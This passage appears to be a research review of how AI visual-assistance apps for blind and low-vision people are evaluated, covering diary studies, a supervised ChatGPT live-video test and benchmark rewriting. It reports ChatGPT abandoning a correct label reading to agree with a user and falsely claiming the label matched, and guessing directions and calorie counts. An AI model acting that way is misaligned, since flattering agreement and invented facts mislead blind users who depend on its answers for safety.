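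Long conversations can't explain much here, because the average one contained only 1.7 questions. A simpler explanation is that the questions were harder than the initial task. In a one-sentence description, the model can mention whatever is most obvious, but when a user asks for an expiry date, it has to report that detail. The model gave false information in response to 34.6% of the 156 questions about text and graphics, compared with 17.3% of the other questions. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by sending the same question with the photo, before any conversation has started.

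An accurate description of a single photo is a poor guide to reliability. Suppose someone photographs a box of tablets and hears "a white medicine box on a kitchen counter". They then ask for the strength and hear 100 mg, but the printed strength is 200 mg. The description still scores 3 out of 3, even though the one fact they needed was wrong.

### Trust and satisfaction

That person might well rate the app highly too. Across the 446 entries with a completed survey, satisfaction averaged 4.13 out of 5 and trust averaged 3.76, between "somewhat trustworthy" and "trustworthy". Only 26 entries (5.8%) had one of the two lowest trust ratings.

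These figures can't be compared directly with the 22.2%, because each rating covers a whole entry and many entries included no question. It would be fairer to compare the average trust in entries with a false reply and in those without one, and the researchers have the data to do this.

Low ratings usually came from participants who had found out that an answer was wrong. One participant asked whether there was blue mould on some cheese, and the app replied that none was visible, but a friend who was there saw mould. Without the friend, the participant might have given the same reply a good rating and eaten the cheese. Another participant gave the lowest satisfaction rating after a wrong seat number caused confusion on a plane, where the mistake was bound to be noticed.

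Trust can also rise without any improvement in accuracy. One woman gradually stopped checking the app's answers after many had turned out right, so she would notice fewer of its later mistakes. According to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), the major commercial products do not indicate how reliable each answer is, so users have little help in deciding which ones to check.

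Ratings still pick up large differences between systems. The same group had run an earlier two-week diary study, which Gonzalez and Collins (2024), in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, carried out with 16 BLV people and an older Microsoft captioning model. Satisfaction was then only 2.76 out of 5. Trust was 2.43, but on a four-point scale. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues converted their own 3.76 to that scale:

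1 + (3.76 − 1) × 3/4 = 3.07.

The rise in description accuracy, from 1.96 to 2.91 out of 3, is less certain. In the earlier study, a description scored 3 if it matched how a person would describe the scene, and only 32% did. A vague but true description could score lower under that rule and still get a 3 in the newer study. GPT-4o is very probably better than the old model, but the change in scoring must account for part of the gain. Rescoring the old descriptions by the new rule would show how much.

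### Experienced users who knew they were being recorded

Everyone in the 2026 study had already used Seeing AI or Be My AI, so they probably knew how to aim the camera and when to doubt the app's answers. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues acknowledge that they missed the experience of beginners. They also note that the diary period ran into the American holiday season, when some participants were travelling.

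People may behave differently when researchers can read their conversations (an observer effect). They might avoid photographing a bank statement, for example, although 91 of the 551 entries contained sensitive content. The app also sent a daily reminder, which may have prompted people to use it when they didn't need to. About 6% of the uses were to find out what the app could do.

The number of entries per person ranged from 5 to 62. The researchers adjusted for this when they calculated what people used the app for and where, so that heavy users would not dominate, but the accuracy figures are unadjusted totals over all questions. Three people asked 28% of those questions, and the artist with the clay sculptures alone asked a tenth. As with ORBIT's most active contributor, a separate average for each person would show how much the accuracy figures depend on the most active users.

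The researchers told participants not to make critical decisions based solely on the app. They were right to, since they expected some of its answers to be wrong, but the study therefore can't show how often people would act on a wrong answer without the warning. Some participants still asked about medicines and doses, so the warning didn't keep risky questions out of the data.

### Live video with two researchers present

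In a supervised test, somebody can step in before a wrong answer does harm. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI released in December 2024 and which lets users point a phone camera at something and talk with ChatGPT about it. Six blind people and two with low vision each spent two hours with it. The researchers recruited them through local accessibility organisations, earlier contacts and word of mouth, and paid each of them $50 plus travel costs.

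There were nine tasks, four with objects and five that involved rooms, buildings or the area outside.

| Task | What the researchers had prepared |
|---|---|
| Describe a souvenir cup | A cup with colourful pictures and text |
| Tell two spice bottles apart | Chilli lime seasoning and oregano |
| Sort four spray bottles by brand and scent | Two identical grapefruit bottles and two of another brand with different scents |
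| Find the chocolate with the most cocoa and the apple juice with the fewest calories | Three bars with 55%, 65% and 70% cocoa, and three cartons |
| Find an umbrella in a room | An umbrella on the table in front of the participant |
| Find the stairs or the lift | A starting point about 6 metres from both |
| Learn enough about a building's interior to discuss it with friends | A starting point in the atrium |
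| Find a sheltered outdoor bench | A bench at the entrance of the next building |
| Describe the surroundings to a taxi driver | A starting point near buildings, swings and a distant car park |

Two researchers walked with each participant and intervened when necessary. Participants could ask the researchers for help at any time and could mute ChatGPT to talk to them privately.

ChatGPT did best when the object was still and the answer was in view. It correctly read the cocoa content of all three chocolate bars for a man with low vision. It asked another man to angle his bar to reduce the glare on the label. When he said he wasn't sure how, it told him to tilt the bar away from the light, and then it read the label. A woman with a little usable vision couldn't make out the glass doors she was looking for. ChatGPT told her to walk towards the bright area, and she found the entrance while also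 listening for people coming in.

ChatGPT did much worse when it had to speak unprompted. One man asked it to tell him when the main label of a bottle came into view, and it agreed. He turned the bottle all the way round and heard nothing. Another participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before finding it. ChatGPT told one man it could describe the view as he moved the camera, then fell silent when he did. Google's Guided Vision is meant to provide this kind of running description.

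ChatGPT's directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear. It told one participant there was a staircase behind her, but the researchers found none there in the video. It told another that the lift was behind a wooden door. When questioned, it said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It also guessed when asked for the calories in the juice, giving a typical range of 150 to 170 per serving, although every carton in the test had 35 or 100.

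ChatGPT also changed correct answers too easily. It correctly identified two bottles as ruby grapefruit, but when the woman holding them asked whether they were peppermint citrus, it changed its answer to match, with an apology for the first answer and a false claim that the label read peppermint citrus. She later remarked that ChatGPT tends to confirm whatever the user suggests.

Several participants told ChatGPT that they were blind, but this rarely helped for long. It still asked people whether they could read a label or see a sign. OpenAI's warning against using the feature for navigation appeared on screen too briefly for a screen reader to read it aloud.

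Chang and colleagues do not report how many tasks people completed, because they wanted to observe how people used ChatGPT and let participants stop when they liked. The study is good evidence that these failures happen, but it does not measure how often.

### What each setting can reveal

Chang and colleagues had placed the umbrella themselves, so they could tell when a participant was searching in the wrong direction. In a diary study, researchers usually have only the photo. One VisionPal user had dropped his earphones outside and asked whether there were headphones on the floor. If they were just out of frame, "no" would be a correct answer, but he needed to be told to move the camera.

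The supervised tasks were less realistic because nobody needed the umbrella. Two hours is also too short for a participant to start trusting the app and stop checking it. The researchers' presence probably also changed how people moved. Somebody might follow doubtful directions further than usual, knowing a researcher would stop them before a step, while another person might be more careful because the building was unfamiliar. These effects work in opposite directions, so researchers can't simply correct for them.

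The live video test would not be comparable with the diary study even if it had a published success rate, because the two used different systems and tasks and counted different units. Suppose that in the umbrella search ChatGPT correctly answered "no" seventeen times and then "yes". Under VisionPal's grading, all eighteen replies would be correct, but the search would be only one successful task, and it would have taken far too long.

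### Be My AI in the laboratory and at home

A University of Maryland team observed the same people in both settings. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles* (Mirchandani, October 2026) reported on a Maryland study which found that Be My AI often gives blind users long answers instead of the specific information they need. The study is almost certainly *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which matches the university, the app and the finding.

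Thirteen blind people joined and two withdrew after the first session. The other eleven did five tasks in the laboratory, used Be My AI at home for ten days and then gave an interview. The researchers paid $20 an hour, or $300 for an estimated 15 hours that included an hour a day for the diary. They paid people who withdrew for the parts they had completed, which is fairer than ORBIT's voucher for finishing.

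Be My AI described the whole photo before the user could ask anything. In the diaries, people typed or dictated a median of 10 words per conversation and received 160. One woman who had lost her TV remote just wanted to hear that it wasn't in the picture, so she could quickly take the next one. The app's advice on taking better photos, such as holding the camera steady, was usually too general to help.

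Participants reported success in roughly 79% to 85% of the 363 diary conversations. This measures whether they believed they got what they needed. One woman knew that a salad couldn't have expired as long ago as the app claimed, but a few others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which are hard to check by other means.

The laboratory session had a similar problem with feedback. The researchers asked participants to rate the app's replies while looking for the exit door. One woman answered "helpful" although she had not found the door from the replies alone, and a company that counts thumbs-up ratings would have recorded this as a success. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to be positive about the technology they were testing.

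In another case, Be My AI read the price of a dog bed as $699.90. When the user asked whether it was actually $69.99, the app corrected the price. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had reprocessed the picture or simply agreed with the user. ChatGPT similarly accepted the user's peppermint suggestion, which was wrong. Testers can't tell a real correction from agreement using the transcript alone, so they need to know what the label says.

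The diaries also suggest that people now ask different questions. Identification made up 44% of a VizWiz sample but only 9% of these conversations, probably because Be My AI's first description usually names the object. If a new benchmark kept the old mix, many of its questions would cover a need that the first description often meets. About 10% of the conversations were about where something was, although the app's terms state that it isn't a mobility aid.

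Before publishing the conversations, the researchers went through them one by one with each participant. They pointed out any personal information they had found and asked whether to share the conversation in full, with parts removed, or not at all. Participants withheld ten conversations, and the researchers removed details from 43 images or texts. As in AccessShare, people could decide after learning what their photos showed.

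The public dataset, Ask&Prompt, has 408 conversations, each with the user's goal and whether they felt they had achieved it. Researchers can use the photos to test newer models, but many of the follow-up questions respond to what Be My AI said. If a newer model gave the expiry date in its first reply, the user would have had no reason to ask for it.

Some newer diary studies test a different kind of help. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) describes one from September 2026, in which eight blind people spent three weeks using an AI agent that operates a computer for them. With GPT-5, the agent carried out 52.5% of the commands the researchers evaluated. Researchers can often check on the screen afterwards whether such a command was carried out, whereas a photo may not show whether an app was right that the cheese had no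 mould.

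## Blind people as judges of answers: Eye4B and the rewriting of EgoBlind

A sighted person has to check whether a piece of cheese has mould, but a blind person can judge whether a reply about it is useful. Most benchmarks leave both judgements to sighted people, though VizWiz-LF had blind and low-vision evaluators rate how plausible its answers were.

The two judgements overlap a little. In one example, a user asks how to enter the first building on the left. The model's answer places the building at 11 o'clock, 15 to 20 metres away, but its directions are to turn right towards 10 o'clock, walk 5 to 7 steps and continue for another 3 to the entrance. 10 o'clock is on the left, and ten steps cover only about 7 metres. A blind person can notice both contradictions without the photo, but somebody has to look at the photo to find out where the door is.

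### Eight people rate navigation replies

The example comes from Eye4B, a dataset that An, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can LVLMs and Automatic Metrics Capture Underlying Preferences*. (LVLMs are large vision-language models.) They asked eight BLV people in South Korea, three totally blind and five with some sight, to judge replies of this kind. Seven were men, and all but one were between 48 and 55.

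The researchers chose about 1,150 clear photos of streets and rooms. GPT-4o mini wrote requests that a blind person might make in each place, and 24 sighted annotators removed the unsuitable ones. GPT-4o mini and five smaller open models then wrote the replies.

Six of the BLV participants took part in the first round, which was in person. For each request, they judged one reply from a small model and one from GPT-4o mini. They explained their scores for the first 10 requests, then scored 10 to 13 more without explanation. Each received about $34 for 60 to 90 minutes, the same as the sighted annotators.

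| Criterion | What participants judged | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Afraidness | Whether their fear decreased after hearing the reply | Low |
| Nonactionability | Whether it included actions they could not carry out | Low |
| Sufficiency | Whether it gave enough information | High |
| Conciseness | Whether it was short enough | High |
| Overall | How good it was as a whole | High |

The first criterion is confusing, because somebody whose fear had decreased might give a high score. The interviewers may have cleared this up in person.

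An and colleagues don't explain how participants learned what was in the photos. Those with some sight may have made out part of them, but the others apparently had only the request and the replies. The researchers had first removed replies that didn't match the photo, because even GPT-4o mini often invented objects or gave wrong directions. Removing them is reasonable in a study of preferences, but it means the ratings can't show which model is safest to follow, since an unchecked reply could be just as reassuring and still send the user into a bollard.

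All six participants wanted concise replies. Five objected that many replies ignored how blind people get around, for example by mentioning colours or telling them to "look at the object". Several disliked general warnings, such as being told to watch out for cars. GPT-4o mini often added these, which is probably why most participants preferred the smaller models. A sighted annotator might well have rated the same warnings highly for being cautious.

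Participants also wanted different things. One preferred distances in steps because they were more intuitive, and another preferred metres because they were more objective.

### A new format and no common preference

The researchers used this feedback to give the replies a fixed format: a description of the scene, the main obstacles, then numbered steps. Two of the first six participants and two new ones compared the old and new replies online, using a screen reader. Each pair of participants judged the same 24 comparisons.

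| Participant | Set | Preferred the old reply | Preferred the new reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 17 | 7 |
| P7 | 1 | 17 | 7 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| P8 | 2 | 11 | 12 |

The new format won 48 of the 96 comparisons, or half. P8's choices were close to that average, but the other three participants had strong preferences in opposite directions.

An and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Like the alpha used for the product captions, it adjusts for chance:

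κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

P1 and P7 each preferred the old reply about 71% of the time. If they had chosen independently, they would still have agreed on about 59% of the comparisons. Their kappa of 0.38 means they actually agreed on about three quarters. P2 and P8 had a kappa of 0, so they agreed no more often than chance would predict, about half the time.

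Some of the disagreement came from differences between the scenes. P8 found the numbered steps unnaturally broken up for a simple place with few obstacles. Several participants found the same format helpful for a distant building with obstacles in the way. Always scoring numbered steps higher would therefore be wrong for some users and scenes.

### Automatic metrics miss these preferences

The researchers also tested whether automatic metrics could predict the first-round ratings. They used a version of Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of replies and checks whether the metric and the person rank them in the same order. Without ties, it is

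τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

| Metric | Match with sighted people's ratings of captions | Match with BLV people's overall ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| BLIP-S | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Context-Aware CLIP | Not tested | −0.05 |
| Eye4B-S | 0.52 | 0.10 |

A tau of 0.57 means that the metric and the person rank about 79% of pairs in the same order. At 0.10 the figure is 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With only 98 rated replies, an unrelated metric could easily reach 0.10 by luck.

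The failure is real, but the test was also hard for metrics that measure how well text matches an image, because the researchers had already removed the replies that matched badly. The remaining replies differed mostly in style and detail, and they were much longer than the captions these metrics are usually used on.

The researchers trained Eye4B-S by treating the small models' replies as good examples and GPT-4o mini's as bad ones. This extended the preferences of six people to more than 11,000 training examples, including replies that none of the six had heard. Eye4B-S improved on BLIP-S by only 0.002.

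### Sighted people apply the criteria

Kim, An and colleagues (2025), mostly the same team, wanted far more ratings for *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* They considered it impractical to recruit enough BLV people, so they had 25 sighted annotators rate replies instead. The 2024 paper *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* also used sighted participants to judge whether instructions would help blind users.

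Kim and colleagues recognised that a sighted person can't report a blind person's fear. They replaced the question about fear with checks for physical hazards and invented content, and the question about actions with checks of direction and distance. Sighted annotators are well placed to make these checks because they can see the photo. But they also judged whether a reply contained everything a BLV user needed, which is much harder for them to know.

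The sighted annotators and BLV participants seem to have judged replies differently. Sufficiency correlated at 0.85 with the sighted annotators' overall rating, but at only 0.33 with the BLV participants'. Part of this gap may come from averaging two or three sighted ratings per reply, which removes some random variation. A reply with a general warning about cars also counted as 4 out of 5 on the annotators' safety scale, although BLV participants had found this kind of warning unnecessary.

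Kim and colleagues report that BLV participants strongly preferred the fixed format. That preference is hard to reconcile with the even split in the earlier paper, which lists the same four people for the second round. The later paper may count different comparisons from the same sessions. The later paper also describes the contradictory directions to the building on the left as "a much safer and more actionable guide" than the previous version.

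### How PAVE rewrote EgoBlind's answers

In November 2026, Li and colleagues applied six of these criteria to EgoBlind, whose original reference answers came from sighted students. The criteria were direction, distance, safety and actionability, absence of hallucination, sufficiency and conciseness. Li and colleagues describe them as based on BLV people's preferences, but researchers chose the original five criteria from earlier work before the BLV participants used them, and then adapted them for sighted annotators.

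The rewriting had four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini received frames from the video and scored each original answer from 0 to 100. Answers with at least 85 stayed as they were.
2. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash rewrote the others without knowing their scores, and GPT-4o mini scored them again. This could happen twice.
3. If a question still had no acceptable answer, Gemini wrote a new one from the video, which GPT-4o mini also had to accept.
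4. Four people checked all the rewritten answers against the videos and made sure that they still addressed the original question.

In the second step, an older, weaker model checked whether a newer model's answer was good enough. The result, PA-EgoQA, has 4,762 questions, 549 fewer than EgoBlind. The missing questions probably include some that are hard to answer from the video, and a benchmark should keep those.

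Li and colleagues do not report that any of the four reviewers was blind or had low vision. All four were probably sighted, since their job was to check answers against a video. They were therefore far better placed to judge whether an answer was true than whether it would be useful to a blind person.

### One question and two opposite answers

One user asks whether it is clear to cross the street. The original reference answer was "Yes," but the rewritten answer is that it is not clear, because a three-wheeled vehicle is moving on the right and a black car is parked directly ahead.

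The two answers give opposite advice, so the rewriting changed more than style. If the vehicle was in the user's path, the rewriting corrected a dangerous mistake. If it was moving away, the new answer may be too cautious. A sighted reviewer can determine which is true from the video, but not from preferences about length or format.

Here is how three invented replies would probably score if each answer were the only reference:

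| Reply | Original reference: "Yes" | Rewritten reference: "No", with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | Correct | Wrong |
| "No." | Wrong | Correct |
| "No, a three-wheeler is moving on your right." | Wrong | Correct |

A model that always gave the third reply would go from wrong to correct without any change in the model.

Other rewritten answers also need a blind person's judgement. In one example, a passenger asks where the flight attendant call button is. The original answer was "I don't know", and the new one describes the middle button near the bottom of a touchscreen on the seat in front. The new answer is more informative, but a touchscreen button has no edges to feel. A blind traveller might point out that they could press several other buttons while trying to find it, and that asking a neighbour would be easier.

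In another case, a user asks how to get around some street barriers. The original answer was to move the cane in a small area to the left and right. The new answer is to step left onto the pavement and pass the stone bollards on the right. It gives better directions but removes the advice about the cane. A user might want both, since the cane advice might be what keeps them from hitting a bollard.

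The rewritten answers can also reveal more identifying information. In one example, a user asks what is on a phone screen. The original answer mentions a map, while the rewritten one includes a car's number plate from a ride-hailing trip. A passenger looking for the car would need that number, but it now also appears in a research dataset, and none of the six criteria covers privacy.

### What a gain on the new answers proves

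Li and colleagues trained three models on the original answers and again on the rewritten ones. They tested both versions against rewritten answers.

| Model | Accuracy after training on original answers | Accuracy after training on rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 55.6% | 62.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.1% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.2% | 54.8% |

The gains show that the models learned to give answers closer to the new references. The models may also have become more accurate or more useful, but this test can't show whether they did. If the rewriting had wrongly changed many street-crossing answers from yes to no in both the training and the test questions, a model that learned the same mistake would score higher on accuracy.

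With PAVE, the researchers' full method, InternVL reached 67.0%, compared with 54.4% for the untrained model. Judging by the results for each question type, it answered 138 more of the 1,091 test questions correctly. Of these additional correct answers, 105 were to yes-or-no questions and only 12 were to questions beginning with "where". Most of the gain therefore came from questions that can be answered correctly without describing direction or distance. Some of it could come from the model learning how often the new answers are "no".

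Some answers are also easy to guess. Without any video frames, the three models still scored between 27% and 31%.

PAVE does treat truth and usefulness separately during training. GPT-4o mini decides whether a reply is correct and gives it a quality score from 0 to 5. The model then receives the reward

R = 2C + S/5,

where C is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the quality score. A wrong reply with perfect quality earns 1, while a correct one with the lowest quality earns 2. This is a good order of priorities for somebody crossing a road, provided that the reference answers are true.

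The quality score also appears in the results as the "BLV Score", although no BLV person gives it. In one example, a user asks whether the way to an escalator is clear, and PAVE answers "No." GPT-4o mini gave this answer 5 out of 5. Somebody standing there would probably also want to know that the obstacle was a pedestrian, who might soon move, unlike a barrier.

GPT-4o mini helped to choose the references, supplied the rewards and graded the final test, so any odd preference it has could affect all three. A better test would have BLV people compare replies from the two versions of a model without knowing which is which, after a sighted person has checked both for errors.

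### Choosing tasks, following guidelines and checking rankings

BLV people can also influence a benchmark without judging its answers. *@Bench* (2024), a benchmark that combines several vision tasks, used a study with seven BLV people to help choose the tasks. Choosing tasks this way can stop researchers from testing skills nobody needs, but it doesn't establish what a good answer contains, for example, which details to read from a medicine label.

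*GuideDog* (2025) represents BLV people's needs through written guidelines. Its dataset has 2,106 human-verified descriptions of street scenes and 19,978 written by a model, all following standards drawn from existing guidance on helping BLV people. Each description covers the surroundings, the hazards and what to do next. Guidelines are easy to apply to thousands of pictures, but they don't reveal when a description follows every rule and is still confusing. "Human-verified" also doesn't by itself mean that a blind person judged a description useful.

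In *Focus Where It Counts*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted captions to mention the most important objects first, so they ranked the objects in each picture using a model trained on records of where people look. Where people look is a doubtful guide to importance, because a cat on a kitchen counter may attract more attention than a hot pan.

Four men with low vision, aged 38 to 73, checked a sample of the rankings. Each ranked the three most important objects in each of 30 pictures, using a description by GPT-5 and a list of candidates. Agreement between their choices and the model's had a kappa of 0.70, which is good on a common scale.

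A kappa of 0.70 corresponds to 76% agreement if chance alone would produce agreement 20% of the time, and to 85% if chance would produce it 50% of the time. Liang and colleagues report neither the raw agreement nor the agreement expected by chance. Only one of the four men judged each picture, so the result can't show whether they would have agreed with each other. The GPT-5 description may also have influenced their choices. The check covered 120 of about 18,000 pictures, and people who are totally blind could not have done it in this form.

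A useful caption must also do more than rank objects well. In the researchers' example of a street crossing, an ordinary model's caption says the light gives pedestrians the right of way, while the caption from their own model mentions the crosswalk first and says the light is green for the cross traffic. A pedestrian needs to know which is true, but the researchers' ordering score checks only whether a caption mentions the right objects in the right order.

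### Dividing the work between sighted and BLV people

The strongest reason to keep sighted annotators is safety. A blind judge might prefer a short, confident "Yes" to a long reply about traffic, with no way of knowing that a vehicle was coming. Low-vision annotators can check some visual facts but may not see a small or distant hazard.

The case for BLV annotators is that sighted people otherwise decide what counts as useful. Tang and colleagues make a similar case for having people who stutter label speech. They compared the original labels of 2,621 speech clips with labels from researchers who stutter. In 288 clips, the original annotators had marked a drawn-out sound as stuttering but the researchers had not. The reverse happened in only 35. One of the researchers explained that a long "um" may just mean the speaker is thinking.

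The comparison with blindness is imperfect, because people who stutter can hear the recordings they label, but a blind person can't see the photo. For visual assistance, it makes more sense to pair sighted annotators with BLV judges. A sighted annotator could first list the relevant facts, such as where the call button is and what kind it is. A BLV judge could then choose or write the most useful answer, and ask for any missing facts. The sighted annotator would check the final wording against the picture, in case "on the left" had become "on your left" for somebody facing the other way.

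This would cost more than using a model, but probably less than researchers assume. In Eye4B's second round, each person made 24 comparisons for about $34. At that rate, getting three BLV opinions on each of PA-EgoQA's 1,091 test questions would take about 136 sessions and $4,600, plus the sighted annotators' time. Recruitment would be harder, though EgoBlind had already recruited 111 BLV volunteers to rate questions.

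How to handle a disagreement between judges would depend on its subject. If two sighted annotators disagree about whether a vehicle is moving, somebody should watch the video again. If P1 wants more detail and P2 wants numbered steps, neither is wrong, and a majority vote would make the benchmark worse for one of them. Researchers could keep both versions as reference answers and publish results for each preference. They could also attach a short user profile to some questions, for example describing a cane user who wants distances in steps, and test whether a model adapts its reply.
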